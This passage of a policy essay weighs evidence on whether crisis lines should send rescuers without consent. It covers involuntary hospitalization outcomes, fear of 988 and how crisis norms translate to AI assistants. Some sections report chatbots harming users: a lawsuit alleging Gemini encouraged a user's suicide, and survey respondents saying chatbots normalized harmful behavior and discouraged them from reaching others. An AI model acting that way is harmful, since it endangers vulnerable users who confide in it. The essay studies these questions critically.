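Longer follow-ups are a little less reassuring. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed survivors for 37 years and found that some were still dying by suicide near the end of that period. Researchers often estimate that 10% to 15% of people who survive an attempt eventually die by suicide. Most do not, but their risk stays far above that of the general population. It is highest in the first months and years, so rescuers who save someone's life and then provide no support leave that person without help when the danger is greatest.

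### What people say afterward

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Almost 70% said the call had done a lot to stop them from killing themselves, and another 18.5% said it had done a little. No one said the call had made things worse in this respect, although 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since then.

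These interviews are good evidence that callers value the conversation, but they provide no evidence about rescue, because counselors did not invite anyone who needed emergency services to take part. Even if counselors had invited them, the researchers could not have interviewed people who later died, and people who were angry about a police visit might have declined.

Smaller studies do include people who experienced coercion. *Service users' perspectives on acute, outreach and outpatient psychiatric crisis interventions* is based on interviews with 25 people who had been through a psychiatric crisis. A crisis team took part in every case and the police in eight. Five people described coercion. Some were admitted compulsorily, and others felt they had to cooperate because force might follow. Interviews like these can show what coercion is like, but not how often it leads to another suicide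 attempt.

### Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital

Some dispatches end with a talk at the front door and others with a stay in a psychiatric ward. The risk of suicide is exceptionally high in the weeks after a patient leaves the ward. *Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung et al., 2017) pooled 100 studies and found a rate of 1,132 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first three months. That is about three deaths per 1,000 patients over those months, roughly 80 times the usual American rate.

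Hospitals admit people because they are in danger, so this does not show that hospitals cause suicides. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) cites research in which patients who saw their hospital stay as coercive were more likely to attempt suicide later. But the most desperate patients may be the ones who resist admission, and so meet the most force.

Researchers can try to compare hospitalized patients with patients who have similar records but were not hospitalized. One such study, of people who came to Californian emergency departments after harming themselves, found no clear evidence that hospitalization reduced their risk of suicide. But doctors also decide whom to admit based on things that records leave out, such as how a patient talks about the future, so patients with similar records may still differ in risk. Randomized trials would solve this problem.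 *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* discusses why they face serious ethical and practical obstacles.

### How the Allegheny County study worked

Emanuel, an economist, and her two coauthors studied Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, using a method that has some of the benefits of a randomized trial without being one. When a relative, a police officer or someone else in the county reports that a person is dangerous to themselves or others because of mental illness, the police can take the person to an emergency department. One doctor there can decide to hold them for up to five days. A longer stay needs a court's approval.

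Doctors differ widely in how readily they hospitalize people. Those near the lenient end of the range hospitalized 64% of the people they evaluated, and those near the strict end hospitalized 93%. Patients generally don't choose their doctor, because the next free doctor takes the most urgent case on the list. Two people in similar condition who arrive during the same shift may therefore get different decisions by chance.

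Emanuel and colleagues used that luck in place of a coin toss:

1. They took 16,630 evaluations of adults under 65 between June 2014 and the end of 2023, by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals. They included only each person's first evaluation, since hospitals sometimes send returning patients to a doctor who knows them.
2. For each patient, they worked out how often the doctor had hospitalized other patients, compared with colleagues who worked similar shifts at the same hospital.
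3. They compared what later happened to patients who had happened to get stricter or more lenient doctors.
4. They divided the difference in outcomes by the difference in hospitalization rates.

A made-up example shows why the last step works. Suppose a strict doctor hospitalizes 90% of patients and a lenient one 65%, and each sees 1,000 similar people. The strict doctor hospitalizes 250 more. If 2.5 more of the strict doctor's patients die on average, the 250 extra hospital stays caused 2.5 deaths, or one per hundred. Patients whom both doctors would hospitalize or both would release do not affect the result, because they get the same treatment either way.

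### What the study found

The method gives an estimate for "judgment calls", the people whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would release. They made up about 43% of the sample. According to Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, one doctor told Welle that he rarely felt certain of his decision by the end of an evaluation.

| Outcome within three months, for judgment calls | If released | If hospitalized | Increase in percentage points (rough 95% range) |
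|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide or drug overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% | 1.0 (0.2 to 1.8) |
| Charge for a violent crime | 3.3% | 5.9% | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |

Hospitalization nearly doubled both dangers it is supposed to reduce. After a year, the increase in deaths had grown to 2.4 percentage points, so hospitalization had not merely hastened deaths that would have happened a few weeks later anyway.

The most likely explanation is that being locked in a hospital without warning disrupts the rest of a person's life. Hospitalized people earned about $1,100 less in the following quarter than those who were released. More of them also went to a homeless shelter for the first time in at least a year, though that result is less certain. These findings fit Trans Lifeline's warning that a forced rescue can take away the things that keep people going. Hospitalized people were also no more likely than those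 released to use outpatient care afterward.

The estimate for deaths is uncertain, as the wide range suggests. It combines suicides with drug overdoses, many of which are accidental. In three alternative analyses, the increase shrank to between 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and the researchers could not rule out zero effect. One of these analyses counted deaths whether or not the person had first gone to jail. The study is much stronger evidence that hospitalization did not make borderline patients safer than that it exactly doubled their risk.

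The writer Freddie deBoer, who favors making involuntary hospitalization easier, disputes the method in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. He doubts that patients get their doctors at random, and that doctors affect what happens later only by deciding whom to hospitalize. The researchers have a good answer to the first doubt. Patients' age, sex, history and reason for coming in helped predict whether a doctor would hospitalize them, but not whether they got a strict or lenient doctor.

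The other doubt is harder to settle, because no test can rule out that lenient emergency doctors are also kinder or give better advice to the people they send home. It helps that different doctors treat patients once they reach the ward. A few minutes of kindness or advice would also need a remarkably large effect to explain the whole result.

Welle works for Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, and the county had little to gain from finding that its own system did harm. The department accepted that the system does not always produce the intended outcomes and called for new models of care (Allegheny County DHS, 2025).

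### Why the result does not cover an attempt in progress

The study does not show what hospitalization does for people whom every doctor would admit. Welle thinks it may well help them. Doctors in Allegheny County also hospitalized 78% of the people they evaluated, a high share. Where doctors admit only half, the borderline patients would be more seriously ill and might benefit.

In about 59% of the judgment calls, the person who asked for the evaluation had reported a suicide attempt, so borderline cases were not necessarily mild. But everyone in the study had reached a hospital alive and been seen by a doctor. The study compared holding people there with sending them home, usually with a referral for outpatient care. Someone whose attempt is still in progress may die alone if no ambulance is sent, and no one in the study faced that risk.

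One part of the study is more relevant to dispatch. When a relative or friend reports someone, a county official has to approve the request before the police fetch the person. Calls reach these officials at random, and some approve 73% of requests while others approve 95%. Emanuel and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of being taken in for an evaluation at all, and found no significant effect on deaths or violent crime charges. The estimates leaned toward harm but were too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm.

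The results also mostly do not undermine the soft-paternalist case for rescue. That argument supports holding someone only until a professional has assessed them, and the harm in Allegheny County came from what doctors did after the assessment. A defender of nonconsensual rescue could accept all the study's findings and still conclude that police should bring people in, while doctors should send more of them home. But a crisis counselor cannot control what the hospital does, so if unwanted visits often lead to unnecessary stays, the counselor has to count the harm of such a stay as a possible result of the call.

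### Police and mobile crisis teams

Who responds may matter as much as whether the person agreed to the visit. *Opening the Door Wider to Community Support* (Pollack, Frank and Glied, 2026) describes violent encounters between the police and people with severe mental illness as a serious continuing problem. Police officers shot and killed about 1,000 people a year from 2015 to 2024, according to a database kept by *The Washington Post*. Roughly one in five of those killed, or about 200 people a year, showed signs of mental illness.

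Few of these encounters probably began with a call to a crisis line, though nobody has published a count. Most police visits to people in a mental health crisis end without a shot being fired, so the risk of death from any one dispatch is probably very small. That risk still matters to the decision, because a counselor who sends the police is trying to prevent a death. Officers can also cause nonfatal harm, for example by handcuffing a frightened person in front of their neighbors.

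In Denver, a mobile crisis team made up of a clinician and a paramedic answers some emergency calls in place of the police. *A Community Response Approach to Mental Health and Substance Abuse Crises Reduced Crime* (Dee and Pyne, 2022), the best-known recent evaluation of such a team, found that reports of less serious crimes fell by 34% in the areas the team served, with no detectable rise in violent crime. This suggests that the city could send clinicians without making the streets more dangerous. The study does not show whether fewer people died by suicide, and the team did not take calls that involved weapons or threats of violence.

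*Evaluation of a Mobile Crisis Program* (Scott, 2000) compared 73 crises handled by a mobile team in DeKalb County, Georgia, with 58 handled by ordinary police. The team resolved 55% of its cases without a psychiatric hospital stay, compared with 28% for the police. If hospital stays in borderline cases are as harmful as they seem to be in Allegheny County, that difference could save lives. But the study was small and the cases were not randomly assigned. The DeKalb team also included police officers, so its advantage may have come from adding a nurse rather than from leaving out the police.

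Some counselors studied by Gould and colleagues also sent mobile crisis teams without the caller's cooperation, which the researchers classed as less invasive than calling emergency services. To separate the harm of coercion from the harm of police involvement, researchers would need to compare visits by police and by crisis teams, each with and without consent. No study appears to have compared all four.

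If most of the harm comes from the police, 988 could keep nonconsensual rescue but send mobile crisis teams instead, though this would help less if the harm comes from being overruled. Mobile teams cannot replace an ambulance when someone is already injured, and in many places they are unavailable at night or take too long to arrive.

### What a follow-up study would have to measure

A useful study would include every call in which a counselor seriously considered sending help, even if they decided against it. For each call, the center would record whether an attempt was in progress, whether the person agreed to the visit and who came. Centers do not currently record this information consistently, and Drapeau recommends common rules for collecting it.

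The researchers would then need to find out:

- what responders found at the door, and whether the person needed urgent medical treatment
- whether anyone used force, made an arrest or was hurt
- whether a hospital admitted the person, for how long, and whether they agreed to stay
- what the visit cost them in bills, work and housing
- whether they attempted suicide or died, and from what cause, over the next week, three months and year
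- whether they were glad of the visit once the crisis had passed

Following callers for a year is difficult but possible. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports on 2,000 young people who had called a suicide prevention hotline in China. Staff reached 82.8% of them at least once during the next year, and 16.8% of those they reached had engaged in suicidal acts. The callers they could not reach were more likely to have begun the call with high suicidal intent, so telephone interviews alone would probably underestimate the rate of suicidal acts. Death records would fill some of that gap, but only for callers the center could identify.

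Finding a comparison group is the hardest part, because no ethics committee would let researchers randomly withhold ambulances from injured people. Researchers could instead use the Allegheny method, because counselors, like the doctors in that study, differ in how readily they intervene. In Gould's study, volunteers intervened without the caller's cooperation on 42.7% of imminent-risk calls, while paid staff did so on 23.7%.

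But a counselor, unlike an emergency doctor, also gives the treatment. Volunteers were less likely to get callers to cooperate, so their callers might do worse even if nobody sent the police. Comparing supervisors might work better, since they approve dispatches but seldom speak to the caller, if chance decides which supervisor is on duty.

Such a study would have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of callers at imminent risk would die within three months without a dispatch and 1% with one. A randomized trial would need about 2,300 callers in each group to detect that difference reliably. If strict and lenient supervisors differed by 20 percentage points in how often they approved a dispatch, the study would need about 58,000 callers in each group. The whole 988 network may receive around 140,000 imminent-risk calls a year, judging by its call volume and the share of calls that centers have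 classified this way, so a national study could be large enough within a year or two, but a study of a few centers could not.

Researchers could still run randomized trials of some decisions that follow a call. When a mobile crisis team and the police are both available and nobody is injured, researchers could randomly assign which one goes. They could also test follow-up after the visit. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* covered 843 people who had left a psychiatric hospital and declined further care. For five years, half of them received short, caring letters that asked nothing of them. This group had a lower suicide rate than the others, and the difference was significant for the first two years.

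## Whether fear of intervention stops people from speaking

Even a perfect study of dispatches would leave out the people who never called because they feared a dispatch. If there are many of them, a rule of sending help could save lives among callers and still increase deaths overall.

Some made-up numbers show how this trade-off works. Suppose 600 people in serious danger would confide in a crisis line that never sends help unasked. If talking prevents four deaths for every 100 people who confide, this line prevents 24 deaths. A second line also sends rescuers as a last resort, and so prevents five deaths per 100. If the possibility of rescue deters nobody from confiding, the second line prevents 30 deaths. If it deters 120 of the 600, both lines prevent 24, and if it deters more than that, the second line prevents fewer deaths than the first.

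The break-even point is the extra benefit of rescue divided by the combined benefit of talking and rescue, which here is one in five. The more a conversation helps by itself, the fewer people a rescue rule can silence before it does more harm than good. The example also assumes that rescue harms nobody and that the people silenced are in no more danger than those who still talk. If they are in more danger, the break-even point is lower.

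People may also disclose only part of what they are thinking. *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts around the time of a pregnancy, quotes a participant who told a therapist about the thoughts but not about being close to acting on them, for fear of being hospitalized. A crisis counselor who heard only about the thoughts might not judge the risk to be imminent.

### What people expect from 988

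Pew Charitable Trusts' *Most U.S. Adults Remain Unaware of 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2023) reports on an April 2023 Ipsos poll of 5,052 adults, in which 41% were concerned that 988 would send police and 40% were concerned that they would be forced to go to the hospital. Among people with a mental health issue, the figures were 56% and 55%. Only 13% of adults knew both that 988 existed and what it was for, so most were judging a service that the pollsters had just described to them.

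Later surveys found at least as much concern. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* (Ueda, Heflin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,894 adults aged 18 to 50, with extra recruitment from racial minorities. The most recent poll, the *Summer 2026 988 Spotlight* by Ipsos for the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), covered 2,046 adults.

| Date of survey | Concerned about police | Concerned about forced hospitalization | Likely to contact 988 |
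|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 41% | 40% | 72% |
| February–March 2024 | 50% | 48% | 72% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The surveys differed in their samples and questions, so the table does not show that fear has grown. The 2026 poll counted anyone who was at least "somewhat" concerned. Only 19% were "very" concerned about police and 14% about forced hospitalization (NAMI/Ipsos, 2026).

Many people evidently worry about 988 but would use it anyway. In the 2026 poll, at least 23% of adults must have been both concerned about police and likely to make contact, because the two groups add up to 123%. But the question about contacting 988 covered a crisis affecting "yourself or someone you know", and people may be more willing to call for a friend. NORC's *After 3 years 988 suicide crisis lifeline still largely unknown* reports that only 48% of adults would call or text if they were having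 suicidal thoughts themselves.

Whether people stay silent depends on what they believe a service will do. Callers who don't know that 911 can locate their phones have no reason to hold back because of it. If 988 ended rescue without consent, people would stay afraid until they heard about the change and believed it.

### Stated fear and measured avoidance

Groups that fear 988 more may also use it more. In the 2026 poll, 69% of LGBTQ+ adults were concerned about police, compared with 49% of other adults. 11% of LGBTQ+ adults said that they or someone they knew had contacted 988 while in crisis, compared with 5% of other adults. The poll included only 166 LGBTQ+ adults, so these figures are rough.

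People in serious distress show a similar pattern. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which 6% of people in serious distress had used 988 for themselves, compared with 0.2% of people with no distress. But those in serious distress were slightly less likely to say they were "very likely" to use it in future (22%, compared with 26%). People in distress have far more reason to call, so fear could keep many of them from calling a service even if they still made most of the calls it received. To measure avoidance, researchers would need to know how many more people would have called without the fear.

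Ueda and colleagues provide the most worrying figures. Of the people who had thought about killing themselves in the past year, 58% were likely to use 988, compared with 74% of other respondents. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for depression, stigma and other differences. People with suicidal thoughts were also more concerned about police. Respondents who already knew of 988 were as worried about police as those who did not. But the researchers did not test whether fear of police made people less willing to call. People may also avoid 988 because they think it won't help or do not want to be stopped.

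Research suggests that fear of intervention is a common reason patients withhold things from clinicians, though not the only one. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts. Of these clients, 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalization, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, about 37% of people who had been suicidal had kept it from their clinician. More than 70% of people gave embarrassment as a reason, making it the most common, but that figure also covers people who had hidden depression, abuse or sexual assault.

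It is also unclear whether the people who stay silent are the ones in most danger. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had told nobody, but that these people tended to have the thoughts less often and to be less distressed. In *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, by contrast, those with the most severe symptoms held back the most. Officers filled in the same questionnaire twice, once for their employer and once anonymously, and reported only about three-quarters of their symptoms to the employer. The study measured actual concealment, not just stated fear, but officers may have been protecting their careers, which a crisis line does not threaten in the same way.

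### Suicide rates under different laws

Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, studied American state laws that require therapists to break confidentiality when a patient credibly threatens someone else's life. Edwards estimated that these laws raised teenage suicides by about 9% and had no such effect among adults. If the increase happened because the laws stopped teenagers from confiding in therapists, it is the harm that opponents of forced rescue predict. But the laws concern threats to others, and states that adopted them may have differed in other ways that affected teenagers.

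Dillbary, Edwards and Vars (2018), in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide*, found a similar increase but explained it differently. Suicides were 9.3% higher in states where psychiatrists, but not other doctors, could be liable for malpractice that led to a suicide. They think psychiatrists responded by avoiding high-risk patients. Liability for other doctors, who can't choose their patients so easily, was associated with 10.7% fewer suicides. A duty to protect people can therefore lead helpers to avoid or end conversations too, as when a company that fears lawsuits ends a chat at the first mention of suicide.

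### People who confide in AI

For *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American adults what they want from AI when they confide in it. All had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In that year, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The researchers analyzed Reddit posts to develop the survey questions.

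Fear of intervention was a secondary reason for turning to AI. The most common reason, which 62.4% gave, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, followed by fear of judgment or misunderstanding. About one in five (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One said nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's, if they were admitted to hospital. Only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason.

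Participants then ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves and partly want to do it. Their favorite was acknowledging what the person had said and then showing standard crisis resources. They were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

Varadarajan and colleagues compared groups using a score based on how participants ranked six responses. Three of the responses kept the person engaged in the conversation, and the other three gave crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. A participant's score is their average rank for the first three minus their average rank for the other three. It ranges from +3, for someone who put all the resource and handoff responses in the top three places, to −3, for someone who put them all at the bottom. Zero means no preference.

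The average score was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with them, and only +0.07 among people with two or more risk markers. The people at highest risk were, on average, close to neutral about resources and handoffs rather than opposed to them, though an average near zero could also result from sharply divided opinions. The score also counts a phone number and a live handoff as the same kind of response, so it does not measure what participants thought of police.

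The respondents had already chosen to confide in AI, and they were answering questions about a hypothetical message. People who prefer a crisis line or a friend may be missing from the sample, so the scores probably do not describe suicidal people in general.

### Whether referrals lead people to help

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the participants. Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between that suggestion and contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link) or a trusted person (0.91). When a chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer, the odds ratio for contacting a trusted person was 2.00. If 20% of people would otherwise have made contact, that would correspond to about 33% doing so. Suggesting a friend, relative or peer was also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggesting professional or crisis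 support was.

The survey cannot show that either kind of suggestion caused anything. Participants answered once about the whole past year, so someone may have called a sister before the chatbot mentioned her. A chatbot is also more likely to suggest calling a sister to someone who has said they are close, and that person was already more likely to call. People who called may also remember the suggestion better than people who ignored it.

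The lack of an association with professional referral is just as hard to interpret. Chatbots may more often refer people who are doing badly and are least able to pick up a phone, which could hide a real benefit. The 95% range for the odds ratio is 0.66 to 1.86, which is compatible with a sizable benefit or a sizable harm. Nearly everyone had received a referral, so there were also few people to compare them with.

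Randomized trials avoid most of these problems. In 2017, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested a way to make referrals more effective on Koko, a peer-support app (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). Software flagged 1,580 users as possibly in crisis, and all of them saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment group, only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use one. The app asked the rest what was stopping them and answered their concern in a few sentences. Reported use of crisis services over the next several hours was 23% higher in the treatment group than among users who got only the list.

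The trial does not show how much fear of the police mattered, because only 41.3% of users answered the follow-up question and the app also addressed several other concerns. The most common obstacles were that people "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense. Users who feared the police read that rescues without consent happen in less than 1% of cases, but the rate is about one in four for callers at imminent risk.

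A later Dutch trial was less successful. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomized 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact the national helpline. Half received a message about their particular obstacle and half got general advice. Among those who finished, people who got the tailored message said they were slightly more likely than the others to get in touch later, but 33.1% of them clicked the helpline link, compared with 35.7% of the others.

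People who do accept a referral often don't follow up on it. Spahn and colleagues cite a follow-up of callers to 988's predecessor in which 44% of those referred to mental health care used it. The study had no comparison group, so some of them might have found care without the referral.

### Experience or the crisis itself

One explanation for the falling score in Varadarajan's survey is that people at high risk know from experience what helps them. Some have called a crisis line and found it useless, or lost a job because of a hospital stay. People who have never been suicidal may assume that a handoff leads straight to good care. The Allegheny County results suggest that fear of the hospital is sometimes justified.

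But people can dislike an intervention that works and prefer a chatbot that is unsafe. Participants with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from AI as the others, but more harm. Among those who had actively thought of killing themselves, 66.7% said that a chatbot had normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an ungrounded belief, compared with 44.1% of the rest.

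The other explanation is that the crisis itself makes people refuse help. Psychologists call this help-negation, and Jaroszewski and colleagues list it among the obstacles especially common in suicidal people. The wish not to be a burden fits this explanation well. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them, and a suicidal person may underestimate it even more. If so, that person may later be glad someone ignored their refusal.

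Help-negation explains this survey's results less convincingly, because the score compares people by their experiences over the past year, and many of them were probably not in crisis on the day they ranked the responses. A preference people still hold when calm is harder to dismiss as a symptom. Both explanations could be partly right, for different people or for the same person at different times.

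The trade-off remains even if a crisis makes someone unreasonably afraid of the police, because a rule of sending the police will still keep that person quiet. The reasonableness of the fear matters when deciding whether a helper may override a refusal, but it does not change how many people stay silent.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could follow the same people for a year and ask them to rank the six responses every few weeks, and again whenever their suicidal thoughts got worse. If the crisis causes people to refuse a handoff, their interest in one should fall as the thoughts intensify and recover afterward. If experience causes the refusal, their preference should stay steady between crises and change mainly after a hospital stay, a police visit or a disappointing call. Researchers could also compare people in similar danger who have had different experiences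 of being helped.

Neither comparison would show whether people are right about what helps them. To test that, researchers could ask people which response they prefer, then randomly assign them to either a live handoff or a longer supportive conversation that still offers crisis resources. If people are right about what helps them, those who get the response they prefer should be more likely to reach further help and less likely to attempt suicide. If people in crisis tend to refuse what would help them, the handoff should work better even for those who did not want it.

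To test whether fear of intervention keeps people silent, 988 could add a plain sentence about emergency services to its greeting and have centers introduce it in random order. Researchers could then count how many callers hang up, how many admit to suicidal intent, and how many people in each center's area die by suicide, including those who never called. OpenAI could run a gentler version by inviting randomly chosen users to set up Trusted Contact and checking whether they become less willing to mention suicide to ChatGPT. It would also have to ask them whether they had started telling someone else, because users who stop mentioning suicide in the chat may be talking to a person instead.

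## Whether the reasons for crisis norms hold for AI assistants and for other harms

Crisis lines developed their norms for conversations between a trained person and someone who had asked for help. A user may mention suicide to an AI assistant they opened to fix a spreadsheet. Each norm relies on particular features of a crisis line, some of which an assistant lacks.

### The crisis counselor and the AI assistant

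| | Crisis counselor | General AI assistant | Crisis norm that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the person came | Distress, their own or someone else's | Almost anything | Asking everyone about suicide |
| What the person knows about the service | It helps people in crisis | It helps with most tasks | Treating contact as consent to rescue |
| Training and supervision | A trained person, with a supervisor on call | A trained model, with no other person in the conversation | Overriding a refusal |
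| Location and local services | Local knowledge, and often a way to trace the caller | What the user says, plus any account details | Choosing the least invasive response |
| Legal duties | Network rules and, for licensed staff, professional law | Referral laws for companion chatbots in New York and California, otherwise mostly unsettled | Breaking confidentiality |
| Memory of past talks | Usually short | Sometimes months or years | Follow-up |
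| Number of users | About 80,000 calls a week to 988 | Over a billion people a week for ChatGPT | Having a person review each decision |
| Commercial interest | Usually a charity or public service | Usually a company that gains when people use it more | Urging the person to turn to someone else |

Counselors at 988 ask everyone about suicide because anyone who contacts 988 may be thinking of it. The same rule would not work for an assistant. If ChatGPT asked each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, and each took five seconds to answer, they would spend about 1.7 million hours a week on the question, and most would soon dismiss it without reading. An assistant has to wait for some sign of danger, but can then ask as plainly as a counselor would.

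What the user came for also affects how a crisis reply sounds. Kaveladze and colleagues imagine a young person whose chatbot has spent months playing a zany alien friend. Suddenly switching to the voice of a crisis helper might be jarring, but staying in character could be just as bad. Crisis-line counselors don't have this problem because their callers expect to talk to a counselor.

Supervision matters most when a helper wants to overrule someone. At Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers answer text messages, supervisors follow conversations as they happen and give feedback later, according to *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) by danah boyd, a founding member of its board. An AI assistant's reply normally reaches the user before any person has seen it. That is tolerable for supportive conversation, because developers can test thousands of replies in advance,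 but those tests can't replace having a person review the particular case before the police set out.

Crisis Text Line's counselors look up local services based on where texters say they are. An assistant can also ask users where they are, and that may be enough for a referral. But a counselor also needs to know whether the nearest mobile crisis team has anyone on duty that night before deciding that the police are the only option left, and this is much harder for an assistant to find out.

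Crisis lines and AI assistants differ less in memory than they seem to. Crisis Text Line stores conversations so that a second counselor can take over or a texter can come back hours or days later. Texters can have the record deleted by sending a code word. An assistant can go back much further, for example to a safety plan the user made months earlier. But Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems generally lack protections like those American law gives medical records, and that users often do not know how long a company keeps their conversations or whether it trains models on them.

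When Crisis Text Line has too few counselors, software reads the first messages and moves people who seem to be in the most physical danger to the front of the queue. This troubled boyd for years, because first messages can be a poor guide and the signals can be biased. An assistant can talk to everyone at once, so it doesn't have to ration conversation, but there is a queue again if the company wants a person to review cases.

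### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The best-known legal reason for a helper to break a confidence comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Lior (2026) recounts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his clinicians he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined and told the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to avoid her. He then killed her, and her parents sued.

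In *Tarasoff*, the court held that once a therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable person, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. A later California statute lets therapists meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a warning without requiring one, and four that recognize neither. One dissenting judge feared that the duty would lead dangerous patients to avoid treatment or say less in it. Critics of 988 have a similar fear about suicidal callers.

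Lior thinks courts should consider a similar, narrow duty for AI companies. If a company's software flags a conversation and its staff then read it, the company may know about a danger that nobody else knows about. But *Tarasoff* leaves at least three questions unanswered.

One question is whether the company's relationship with the user is the kind that creates a legal duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California declined to require pastors and other "nontherapist counselors" to refer someone to a professional once suicide is foreseeable. PastPaperHero's *Nally v. Grace Cmty. Church of the Valley*, a study guide, lists the court's concerns as entangling judges in religion, discouraging religious counseling, and the difficulty of proving that counseling had caused a suicide. The concern about religion doesn't apply to OpenAI, but the concern about discouraging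 counseling does, since a company that fears liability may stop its assistant from discussing suicide at all. *Nally* shows that hearing about suicidal thoughts does not automatically create a duty, but it does not rule one out for AI companies. In 2018 the same court held that universities must protect students from foreseeable violence in class, so California's judges are willing to recognize new relationships that create a duty.

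Another open question is whether the duty covers suicide. In *Bellah v. Greenson*, the California Court of Appeal declined to extend *Tarasoff* to a patient's suicide, although the psychiatrist had concluded that the patient was disposed to suicide and had recorded this in his notes. According to CAMFT, the professional association for California's marriage and family therapists, the court reasoned that a broad duty to disclose could rupture the relationship with the client and might increase the risk of suicide.

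Lior suggests that a duty would be easier to impose on AI companies than on therapists, because confidentiality is weaker in software. The legal protection is weaker, but the court in *Bellah* was also worried about what clients would do if they stopped trusting the person they confided in. A user may rely on an assistant's silence whether or not the law protects it, which is a problem for Lior's argument.

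The third difficulty, which Lior admits, is predicting who will hurt someone. OpenAI suspended a user's account in June 2025 and considered telling the authorities, but decided the messages did not meet its threshold of immediate risk to others. The following February, the user carried out a mass shooting in British Columbia. The warning signs, which Lior calls clear, are clearer in hindsight, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Lior also warns that too broad a duty could encourage companies to stop looking for danger so they could not be blamed for knowing about it, though she expects courts to reject willful blindness.

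Litigation may settle some of this. In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to end his life so that the two could "be together". The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in a separate case, over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That case concerns violence against others, where *Tarasoff* is strongest, so a win for OpenAI on the duty to warn would make a similar duty for suicide look less likely, while a loss would leave the question about suicide open.

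Even if courts create a duty, it need not be a duty to call the police. *Tarasoff* requires reasonable care, and Lior suggests that for suicide this might mean restricting the account or alerting an emergency contact the user has named.

### Crisis Text Line, Loris and Koko

Crisis Text Line lost some of its users' trust by sharing their messages with a for-profit company after the conversations had ended. The board wanted income that did not depend on donors, so it let the service's founder start the company, Loris.ai, to teach businesses the skills that counselors had learned. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in Loris and gave it access to messages without identifying details. By August 2021 Loris was offering software that helped customer service agents judge a customer's mood. After Politico reported on the arrangement, Crisis Text Line ended it on 31 January 2022 and asked Loris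 to delete the data, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. Crisis Text Line said Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020.

Crisis Text Line also said that every texter had consented, because its first automatic reply included the terms of service. But boyd writes that she knew nobody in crisis would read them. The privacy group EPIC argued that commercial use of crisis messages is unethical however thoroughly an organization anonymizes them.

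boyd's own position was more complicated. She thought it would have been unethical *not* to use old conversations to train counselors, even without explicit consent, because the next person in crisis would benefit. She voted for Loris partly in the hope that teaching these skills widely would leave fewer people needing a crisis line. Software for handling customer complaints is a long way from that, and she now says she would vote differently.

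An AI company faces the same choice with far more conversations. It can give boyd's reason if it uses them to improve how its model answers suicidal people, but it is closer to Loris if it uses them to make the product more appealing in general. Its users have no easy way to tell which it is doing. At the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer, participants raised the idea of a trusted third party that would hold sensitive conversations and let researchers study them, so that no single company controlled them.

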